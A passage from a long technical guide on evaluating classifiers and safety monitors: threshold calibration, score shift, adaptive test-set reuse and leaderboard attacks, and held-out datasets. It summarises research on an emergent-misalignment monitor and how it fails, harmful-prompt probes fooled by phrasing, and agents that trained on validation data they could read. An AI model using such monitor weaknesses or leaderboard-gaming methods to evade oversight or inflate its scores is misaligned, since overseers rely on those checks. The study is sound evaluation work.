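| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn-then-Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule's 51.7% is roughly what one would expect, because the rule favours thresholds whose observed error is just within the limit, and their true error is about as likely to be just over the limit as under it. When the empirical rule exceeded the limit, it was usually by a small amount, whereas the naive rule sometimes exceeded it by a wide margin. On one moderation dataset with a limit of 15%, 60.9% of the messages that one model allowed under the naive rule were harmful.

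Learn-then-Test isn't always the most cautious choice. With the same limit on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts to chatbots, the naive rule allowed 68.7% of the harmless prompts for a model called Jev, while Learn-then-Test allowed 96.8% and still met the limit with a test error of 12.8%. The naive rule was too strict because the allowed prompts had much lower risk than the limit required.

The 7.8% figure is an imperfect check of the 10% guarantee because it excludes settings where the method returned no threshold. The guarantee limits the chance that the method returns a bad threshold at all, so those settings belong in the denominator. With them included, the share was 12 of 282, or 4.3%. The test errors are also noisy because the test sets have 250 to 1,050 examples, and the settings share six datasets that Messoudi and Mansar split only once each. But these problems are far too small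 to explain the gap between the rules.

The main drawback of Learn-then-Test is that it often fails to certify any threshold. This happened in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a 5% limit. The system must then block everything, or keep every document. Some of these failures are unavoidable with small samples. Even if none of the allowed calibration items is harmful, certifying a limit α requires at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) allowed items, rounded up. With δ = 10%, that is 22 items for a 10% limit, 45 for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. A better classifier also helps. Fine-tuning one small model raised the number of settings with a certified threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36.

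### Why a ranking can transfer when its threshold does not

Messoudi and Mansar took the calibration and test examples for each threshold from the same dataset, as the guarantee requires. A new dataset usually breaks exchangeability. If its benign requests come from different people and concern different subjects, their scores won't be spread evenly among the calibration scores, and the 5/501 calculation no longer applies.

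Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign requests. Now suppose every request in a new dataset scores one point higher or lower, perhaps because they are longer or use different slang.

| Scores in the new dataset | AUC | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught |
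|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| One point higher | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| One point lower | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when they all shift by the same amount. But that shift can greatly change the false positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold. So a high AUC on an unseen dataset doesn't show that a threshold chosen on earlier data still works there.

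In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of transfer. They had eight language models extract terms such as genes and diseases from biomedical texts, then trained a scorer to judge whether each term matched the annotations of the dataset it came from. Its inputs included the number of models that had extracted the term and the term's length and type. The scorer is meant for curators, who would review the high-scoring terms first.

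The target was a precision of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the selected terms should be correct. The researchers chose each threshold by the empirical rule on validation documents and applied it unchanged to test documents. This procedure gives no formal guarantee of reaching the target. When the training, validation and test documents came from the same datasets, precision was 0.939. Over ten splits it averaged 0.944, slightly below the target.

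They then trained the scorer on three datasets at a time, chose the threshold on validation documents from those three, and tested on the fourth. The ranking transferred fairly well. Mean AUC was 0.851, against 0.791 for counting how many models had extracted a term, and the scorer beat the count on all four datasets. With the threshold unchanged, precision averaged 0.910 but varied widely between datasets.

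| Dataset left out | AUC | Terms selected | Precision (target 0.95) | Share of correct terms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.781 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| NCBI Disease | 0.910 | 47 | 0.979 | 10.0% |
| BC2GM (genes) | 0.857 | 280 | 0.771 | 41.5% |
| JNLPBA (proteins, DNA, RNA and cells) | 0.853 | 199 | 0.889 | 16.5% |

The average of 0.910 overstates how well the threshold transferred. BC5CDR counts as a success because its precision was perfect, but the threshold was so high for that dataset that it selected only five terms. On BC2GM, the threshold was too low, and almost a quarter of the selected terms were wrong. On average, the scorer selected 17.0% of the correct terms, compared with 59.2% when all the documents came from the same datasets. The simple count selected 23.0% at its own frozen threshold, with a precision of 0.893, so the scorer's better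 ranking didn't give curators more correct terms to review.

Cao and colleagues link the failures to types of term that the scorer had not seen in training, such as genes in BC2GM. The share of extracted terms that are correct probably matters too, because precision, unlike a false positive rate, depends on how common the positives are. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives has a precision of 90% when 10% of the cases are positive, but only 45% when 1% are. About 40% of the extracted terms were correct in BC2GM and JNLPBA, where precision fell below the target, compared with 51% and 65% in the other two datasets. Four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

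### A monitor for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice. The detector in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run for it. The detector measures how far the model's internal activations have moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty and harmlessness. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6%, and the detector flags it if the predicted rate is.

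The researchers fitted one forest for each of four language models, using checkpoints from four fine-tuning datasets. They call these the calibration datasets, but the detector itself was fitted to them, so they are training data by the definitions used so far.

On three fine-tuning datasets not used in the fitting, the detectors missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. This is a strong result, but the three datasets are a weaker test than they seem. One of them, number sequences with negative associations, never made any of the four models dangerous, so all 217 dangerous checkpoints came from the other two, which contain risky financial advice and subtly false professional advice. Both resemble the bad medical advice that was already in the fitting data.

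When the whole harmful-advice category was withheld, detectors fitted on the other five datasets missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints (95% interval 3.5% to 13.0%). The two tests used different checkpoints, so the increase from 1.8% doesn't exactly measure the effect of the missing category. Removing the extreme-sports dataset as well raised the share missed to the 68.0% mentioned earlier.

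| Language model | Dangerous checkpoints for fitting, without advice data | Missed | Dangerous checkpoints for fitting, also without extreme sports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |

Three of the four detectors had almost no dangerous examples left. The Qwen and Gemma detectors couldn't flag anything, because a random forest predicts an average of the rates in its fitting data, and none of those rates was above 6%. Mistral still had 65 dangerous checkpoints, mostly from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, and its detector missed very little harmful advice. The researchers consider the lack of dangerous examples an important explanation but not a proven cause, because removing a dataset also changes the mix of data in other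 ways.

The threshold was badly placed, but the detectors' ranking also got much worse. AUC, pooled over the four models, fell from 0.978 to 0.674, so no new threshold could have fixed the detectors.

Other tests in the same paper are closer to the example with shifted scores. The researchers had a language model paraphrase the prompts used to find the seven directions. AUC barely changed, falling from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints that the detectors missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 5.1% reduced this share to 4.6%. When the researchers applied the detectors to models fine-tuned by updating all their weights rather than a small added set, AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the detectors missed about 21.6% of dangerous checkpoints.

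### Options for a new dataset

The developer in the running example has two further datasets, and the old threshold has no guarantee on either. If some labels from a new dataset are available, the most direct remedy is to use them to set a new threshold. Keeping the false positive rate within 1% on average takes at least 99 benign examples, and being 90% sure that it is within 1% takes at least 230. For a 5% limit, the minimums are 19 and 45. With so few examples, the threshold may have to be so high that the classifier catches little.

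Cao and colleagues tried this with 25, 50 or 100 documents from the dataset they had left out, keeping the scorer unchanged and testing on the remaining documents. The results were mixed. On NCBI Disease, the share of correct terms selected rose from 10.0% to 68.2% with 25 documents, at a precision of 0.924. On BC2GM, 25 documents raised precision from 0.771 to 0.830 but reduced the share selected from 41.5% to 7.9%. With 100 documents, precision on BC2GM fell to 0.544, though this is very noisy because only about nine terms passed the threshold. On BC5CDR, the share selected never exceeded 0.5%.

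None of the twelve combinations of dataset and sample size reached an average precision of 0.95. The empirical rule leaves no margin for sampling error, so some misses were to be expected. A high-probability method would have made misses less likely, but probably by selecting even fewer terms or none. Local labels seem to help most where the ranking is already good, as on NCBI Disease, but they can't make up for a scorer that puts too many wrong terms near the top.

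Refitting the whole detector sometimes works when a new threshold would not. The forests for emergent misalignment missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A forest refitted on that model's own checkpoints missed 16.4%. But refitting didn't produce a reliable detector for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

Once a developer recalibrates the threshold on examples from a new dataset, that dataset is no longer unseen in calibration, though it is still unseen in fine-tuning. The developer must test the new threshold on other examples from the same dataset, and the result is no evidence of how the threshold will perform on a third dataset.

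To find out how the classifier would do on a dataset with no local labels, the developer should keep the threshold fixed and use the two datasets only for testing. The report should give AUC and the two error rates at that threshold separately for each dataset. For example, an AUC of 0.95 with a false positive rate of 9% suggests that the classifier ranks requests well but needs a new threshold, while an AUC of 0.70 suggests that it needs different training data. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these cases, nor would error rates at a threshold chosen on the test data.

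Without labels from the new dataset, the developer can only state that the threshold is unverified there. Cao and colleagues advise users to treat the old 0.95 threshold as invalid if the new texts contain types of term that were absent from both training and calibration.

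## Using the test set once, and what repeated use costs

The developer now has a frozen classifier, a threshold and 1,000 test examples that nobody has used. One run on them gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Suppose the estimate is 88% and the developer, who had hoped for 90%, changes the learning rate, retrains and runs the test again. The second score is no longer an unbiased estimate, even though no test example has entered the training data, because the developer changed the model in response to the first score. Choosing what to try next based on earlier results on the same held-out data is called adaptive reuse.

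Hardt observes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets away, but machine learning practitioners reused them repeatedly. In theory, repeated use can make a test score almost meaningless. Researchers who measured the damage have usually found it to be much smaller, but the largest of their studies date from 2018 and 2019.

### Guesses fixed in advance

Testing many models does limited harm if the developer could have listed them all before seeing any score. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expectation. For one fixed model, the chance that the test accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k fixed models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound):

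P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)).

| Fixed models tested on 1,000 items | All scores within, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points |

The margin covers every model on the list, including the top-ranked one, so it also limits the selection bias. It grows slowly with k, which appears only inside a logarithm.

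### How 400 scores add up

The bound no longer holds once a submission depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions, where participants submit predictions and see only a score. In a slight variant of this attack, suppose the 1,000 test labels are coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%.

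1. Submit 400 lists of random labels and note each score.
2. Reverse every label in any list that scored below 50%, which turns 49% into 51%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 400 lists, and submit the result.

A random list's score has a standard error of 1.58 points, and its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that. After the reversals, each list is therefore right on about 51.26% of the items. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.5126, or 205, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 votes are, and 200 is half a standard deviation below the mean. The chance of a correct majority is then about 69%. In general, it is

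Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z.

The final submission scores 69% on the test set, 19 points above its true accuracy. Picking the best of the 400 random lists would have given about 54.7%, which is well within the 7-point margin.

The first 400 lists were fixed in advance, and only the last submission was adaptive. But it could have been any of 2⁴⁰⁰ lists, one for each pattern of reversals, so the bound has to cover them all. Replacing 400 with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the bound gives a margin of 37 points. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes adaptive analysis in this way, as an implicit comparison among all the analyses that other data would have led to. It also reports that the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when they are fixed in advance, but in proportion to that number when they are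 adaptive and answered with ordinary averages.

The same trick can raise a real classifier's test score. Suppose two versions are each 90% accurate on the test set and disagree on 100 of the 1,000 requests. With two classes, exactly one version is right on each of those 100. The developer submits 400 random mixtures of their answers, reverses the choices in every mixture that scores below 90%, and takes a majority vote. The formula, with n = 100, gives 94% accuracy on the disputed requests, which raises the overall score to 94.4%. Accuracy on new requests is still only 90%, because the result there is a random mixture of the two versions.

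Few developers would do this on purpose, but they commonly try small changes, keep the ones that raise the score and combine them, which uses the scores in a similar way. Rounding the published scores hardly helps. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for a test set of 1,000 items.

### Thresholdout

One response is to put an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose one called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst has full access to a training set but can only send queries about the holdout. Each query is for the average, over examples, of a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a classifier gets the example right and 0 if not. The algorithm has a threshold T, a budget B and a noise scale σ, and it draws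 all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero.

1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and draw new noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap between the two averages is no larger than the working threshold plus this noise, return the training average.
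5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one, and draw a new working threshold.

Suppose the threshold T is 4 points and the noise is negligible. If a classifier has 92% accuracy on the training set and 90% on the holdout, the analyst receives the answer 92% and learns only that the holdout accuracy is within 4 points of it. If the accuracies are 99% and 90%, the analyst receives an answer near 90% and uses one unit of the budget.

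The theorem behind the algorithm covers m adaptive queries, a tolerance τ and an accepted failure probability β. It sets T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B queries so far have had a training average more than τ/2 away from the truth. The holdout must contain at least some constant times

(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

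examples. The total number of queries m appears only in logarithms, so it can be enormous. The number of overfitted queries matters much more, because the required holdout grows roughly with its square root.

Large neural networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so almost every query would show a large gap and use up some of the budget. But the theorem also holds with any other dataset in place of the training set, so a developer could compare the test split with the validation split instead.

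The proof relies on differential privacy, a property originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any single example barely changes the probability of any output. The majority-vote attack combines many scores that each reveal a little about individual labels, and differential privacy limits how much they reveal. Dwork and colleagues show that if an algorithm with privacy parameter ε chooses a query after looking at n examples, the probability that the query's sample average differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 6·exp(−ε²n). This is only somewhat weaker than Hoeffding's bound for a query fixed in advance.

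The paper on Thresholdout also describes an experiment on artificial data, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked the variables most correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation in the holdout set had the same sign and was large enough, and built a classifier that took a vote among them. With 500 variables picked, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both sets. When the analyst checked the variables through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

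The experiment shows the danger of reusing a test set more clearly than it confirms the theorem, because its settings differed from the theorem's. It used Gaussian noise and a threshold of 0.04 with a tolerance of 0.01, for which the theorem would set the threshold at 0.0075.

### The Ladder and pass-or-fail answers

A leaderboard needs a weaker guarantee than Thresholdout provides, because it only has to be accurate about the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder relies on this by comparing each new submission's error with the best error released earlier. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the earlier best error, and the participant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

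Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the released figure can improve at most about 1/η times. There are therefore relatively few possible histories of feedback, which keeps the union bound over them manageable. With a well-chosen step η, the leaderboard's error after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses them.

This guarantee has little practical value for small test sets. With 400 submissions and 1,000 items, the theorem's explicit formula gives a margin of about 35 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. With 100,000 items, the margin is about 7 points.

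The Ladder does better in trials than in the worst case. In these trials, Blum and Hardt used a version without a fixed step, which releases a new score only if a submission improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They attacked it with random submissions on 4,000 labels. An ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle. The Ladder's ranking nearly matched the original, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

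The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack on earlier leaderboard algorithms and a revised algorithm that resists it better.

*The Generic Holdout*, by Nakkiran and Błasiok, describes a method that reveals even less. The analyst proposes hypotheses one at a time, learns only whether each passes on the holdout, and stops after one or a few passes. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the analyst could in principle have worked out the whole sequence of hypotheses beforehand by assuming that each would fail. The bound for fixed guesses therefore applies again.

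Suppose a colleague of the developer holds the 1,000 test examples, and the developer wants to claim at least 85% accuracy. If the colleague answers "pass" only when a version scores at least 91.7%, the developer can submit up to 400 versions, revising each in response to earlier failed submissions, and the chance of passing a version whose true accuracy is below 85% is still at most 5%. However, a classifier with a true accuracy of 88% will rarely pass. The developer also needs separate data to estimate the passing version's accuracy, as Nakkiran and Błasiok advise for reporting exact results.

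Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), even if all submissions are fixed in advance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer every question in a series of more than about n² adaptive questions. The Ladder avoids this second limit because it doesn't estimate the accuracy of submissions that fail to improve on the best so far.

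### Re-collected image tests

The theory describes what a determined attacker could do. In 2018 and 2019, researchers measured the effects of ordinary use on two of the field's most heavily reused test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both collections of labelled photographs.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) evaluates 30 existing models on a new test set of about 2,000 images, matched to the original mix of subcategories. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet networks fell from 93% on the original test set to about 85% on the new one. But a newer network's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8.

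*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the study to ImageNet, using new test images collected by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

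Newer models' gains over older ones were larger on the new test than on the old one. If adaptive reuse had caused the drops, those gains would have shrunk, because the newest models should have dropped most. Their designers had years of earlier test results to learn from. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder and that the models couldn't generalize even to this small change.

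Results on a re-collected test set are good evidence about how models rank, but weaker evidence about the size of any overfitting. Re-collecting the test set removes the effect of reuse but also changes the population of images, so a single drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed. A small amount of overfitting shared by all the models would also leave their order unchanged.

### The Kaggle competitions

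Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually divides the test items at random into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Because both parts come from the same population, a systematic gap between public and private scores points to reuse of the public part. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

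"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. In the largest, which received 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracy were nearly equal throughout. A speech-recognition contest is a harder test of reuse, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. By the majority-vote formula, a single attacker making that many submissions would reach nearly 99% public accuracy on coin-flip labels. Yet the contest's best tenth of submissions scored slightly higher on the private items than on the public ones. In a contest about insurance purchases, the best submissions had inflated public scores, but only by about 1 point.

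Five competitions had larger average gaps, and each had some other problem. One had a split that wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 test items from only seven people, so far fewer of them were independent. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive reuse, though they say a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

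"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" did not rule out overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In many of them, more submissions had large gaps between public and private scores than random division of the test data would explain, especially among the best submissions. With very large test sets, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so this result is compatible with small effects. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit, and they know that a private score will decide the prize, whereas a benchmark with fully public labels has neither safeguard.

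### Why the damage was small

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers may be following the Ladder's rule without knowing it, by using a test score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Similarity between models also helps, as it does when a developer chooses a version. In the photo-quality contest, the best submissions tended to fail on the same items.

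The number of classes also affects how much test set reuse can bias results. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study the largest bias that any attack can produce with k submissions to a test set of n items. With two classes, it is of the order of √(k/n). With m classes, it is at most of the order of the larger of √(k·log(n)/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring further logarithmic factors. For 400 submissions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, these expressions give 0.09 with two classes and about 0.01 with ImageNet's 1,000. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so only their rough ratio is meaningful. The advantage of having more classes shrinks when there are many submissions relative to test items, because the k/n term doesn't depend on the number of classes.

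The developer's classifier has only two classes, so the number of classes does not protect it against overfitting from repeated use of the test set. Its test set has 1,000 items, a tenth of the size that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. The reassuring results for ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to a small safety benchmark.

### Leaderboards for language models

Reuse now takes forms that the older studies didn't cover. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. They reported that some companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard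 errors too high.

The site's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and replied that their pre-release testing policy was public and open to all developers. New votes should also gradually remove the luck from a published model's score, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of other users. The dispute is therefore partly about what the leaderboard is supposed to measure.

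*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes a stricter view of what counts as use. It argues that researchers should treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network. On this view, a single run can use up a test, because running a commercial model usually means sending every question to the company that owns it. The paper recommends competitions because they continually supply new tasks.

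The argument from how developers ordinarily behave is weaker for automated agents. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted little when feedback was restricted, but often trained on the validation examples when they could read them. An agent can also make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs for one. The Kaggle results come from people working under submission limits and may not hold for agents with unrestricted access to scores.

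### A registered single run

Some researchers now preregister their analysis, fixing it before they open the test set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, calls this too restrictive for modern data analysis, which depends on exploring. A developer can avoid most of the restriction by exploring freely on the validation split and preregistering only the final test.

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, did this for an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. The agent combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed rules for when to answer, ask for clarification or decline. Lee divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, and kept all tasks generated from one template in the same split. Before the test, Lee registered the metrics, tables, comparisons and digital fingerprints of the frozen files. Under this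 plan, Lee could write that the agent "outperforms" a rival only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

Lee ran each system once on the 80 test tasks, but used the validation tasks for six evaluations during development and another to choose a confidence threshold. Lee therefore reports every validation score beside its test score.

| System | Tasks handled correctly, validation | Tasks handled correctly, test |
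|---|---|---|
| Agent, with the confidence threshold | 73.8% | 53.7% |
| Agent, without it | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, prompted directly | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model with examples | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, prompted directly | 16.3% | 10.0% |

Most of the agent's 20-point fall probably has a cause other than reuse. If Lee had chosen the best of seven equally good versions on 80 tasks, the selection bias would have been about 7 points at most. The directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model also fell by 17.5 points. The test tasks came from other templates and were probably harder for most of the systems. Reuse may explain the reversal in the first two rows. The threshold that Lee chose on validation data helped by about 1 point on that data and hurt by about 2.5 on the test,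 though both differences are well within the noise.

Information from the test split had also leaked into the agent before the run. While checking labels, Lee found five phrases in the agent's hand-written word list that matched all 16 test tasks with ambiguous questions and no question in the other splits. The phrases could only have come from the test tasks. Lee deleted them before running any model on the test, but acknowledges that this can't undo other design decisions influenced by knowledge of those tasks. Lee asks readers to treat the result as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure".

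### Held-out splits that shaped the training data

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) makes a more modest claim for its splits. It fine-tunes small language models to manage planned actions when circumstances change. For example, if a supplier loses its certification, the model should suspend the orders that depend on it and continue with the rest. The study has 150 validation scenarios, 100 scenarios of types left out of training, and 100 with new combinations of structures.

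Abouzahra evaluated the final checkpoint of each training run, so the reported splits didn't influence the choice of checkpoint. But the training data and the benchmark had developed alongside earlier evaluations, so, according to the paper, the splits can't be called an untouched final test.

The model trained on the original data wrongly suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had another valid basis. The three models trained on enriched data, which included such cases, made this mistake at most once. Agreement with the correct decisions on the left-out types rose from 78.7% to between 88.0% and 92.0%. The left-out scenarios were still new to the models, but the enriched data covered an idea that those scenarios were designed to test. The gain is therefore evidence that such training works for that idea, but only weak evidence about ideas that the training data did not cover.

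Neither set of training data covered one of the rules, so that rule provides a check. It forbids certain combinations of actions and requires the model to limit the last action in each. On the left-out types, two larger models without the fine-tuning applied the rule correctly in 13 and 14 of 19 cases, while the four fine-tuned models each did so in between 0 and 3. Differences in model size and numerical precision may explain part of the gap. A developer who looked only at the overall agreement would have missed this failure.

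Abouzahra recommends freezing the training data and the analysis plan, then testing on newly written cases with independently checked labels. This would take little work here because a program generates the scenarios, but new scenarios from the same templates would only test the same ideas again.

### The cost of a single run

A test set that a developer may use only once must be large enough to settle the question in that one use. Lee's was too small to settle several of the study's questions. The agent beat the 32-billion-parameter model by 23.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.2 to 37.5, which counts as "outperforms" under the registered rule. But the 80 tasks came from only 10 templates, and when Lee resampled templates instead of individual tasks, the interval widened to between −12.5 and 56.2. With so few templates, the second interval is also unreliable, and Lee concludes that the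 direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

Running the test again wouldn't have helped, because the 80 tasks would still contain the same 10 templates, and any change made in response to the first result would depend on those tasks. For the same reason, Lee couldn't use them to adjust the confidence threshold, or give the larger model the same rules to find out whether the rules or the model made the difference. The plan hadn't included that comparison, so it now needs new tasks.

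A developer can estimate beforehand how large the test set needs to be. Suppose two systems get different results on a fifth of the tasks, and the tasks are independent. With 80 tasks, a single run has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620 tasks. Tasks that share templates are not independent, so for them both figures are too optimistic.

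A trial run on validation data can catch many of the faults that would otherwise waste the one use of the test set. The developer should also save every raw output from the test run. Because Lee saved them, anyone can correct a scoring error and recompute the results without rerunning the models. Corrections still need care, since a person who has seen the scores may be quicker to notice errors that lower them.

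If a second test seems likely, the developer can split the 1,000 test examples into two sets of 500 and leave the second unused until the model has been changed. The new version is then scored on examples that did not influence the change, though the standard error is about 40% larger than with all 1,000. If the developer has already used all 1,000, they should report both results in order and treat the later one as a validation score.

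## Datasets seen in fine-tuning and datasets held out entirely

After one clean run on the 1,000 test examples, the developer in the running example knows roughly how well the classifier does on new requests from the six sources of its training data. But the chatbot's users are a seventh source, and the classifier can score much lower on their requests than on seen datasets (those whose training splits were used to fit it).

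### What a test split shares with its training split

The makers of a dataset usually collect, format and label all its examples in the same way before dividing them into training and test splits. The two splits therefore share the same quirks, and a classifier can score well by using any quirk that correlates with the label. Suppose one of the six datasets contains only harmful requests, each a single short command, and another contains only benign emails. A classifier that labels only short commands as harmful gets both test splits right. Its test score is still an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on those two sources, where short commands really are harmful.

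A classifier can also learn the labelling habits of each dataset it is trained on. One team of annotators may call a question about drug doses harmful while another calls it benign. A classifier that can tell the two datasets apart can agree with both teams on their own test splits, but it hasn't learned the habits of the annotators who labelled a new dataset.

The source alone can give a high score. If dataset d supplies a share w_d of the examples, and a share p_d of those are harmful, a classifier that only recognises the source and outputs its more common label has an accuracy of

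Σ w_d · max(p_d, 1 − p_d)

With two equally large datasets, one 90% harmful and the other 10%, that is 90%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained activation probes on one harmful and one benign dataset at a time, so an example's source fully determined its label. Accuracy was above 98% on test examples from the same two datasets. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used to train the probes, they detected between 0% and 30.5% of the requests, depending on the language model and the training data.

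The researchers tested what the probes had learned by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. The probes still classified most of these as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were evidently responding to phrasing more than to harm. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on the original test splits, so those splits could hardly have revealed the problem.

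### Held out from which stage

A dataset can influence a model at several stages, and "held out" means little until someone names the stage.

| Stage | How a dataset gets in | The two further datasets in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Its text is in the material that the language model learned to predict | Unknown |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its examples and desired outputs adjust the weights | Unseen in the developer's own fine-tuning, unknown for the base model |
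| Preference training | The model learns to favour the responses that people or other models rated higher | Unknown for the base model, and the developer does none |
| Selection | Its scores decide the checkpoint, layer or prompt | Unseen |
| Calibration | Its examples set the probability map or the threshold | Unseen |
| Method design | Someone reads its examples or results before settling the method or the training data | Unseen only if the developer hasn't looked |

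Calling these two datasets simply "unseen" would therefore be an overstatement. The last row is the easiest to forget because nothing in the code shows it.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Testing on two further datasets gives only two results. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation gives one result for each dataset in the collection by training a model on all the other datasets and testing it on that one.

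In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out one dataset at a time to evaluate activation probes that detect malicious prompts. The collection has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model processes. Fomin merged two datasets that had the same setup, which left 17 to hold out. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

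| Protocol | AUC |
|---|---|
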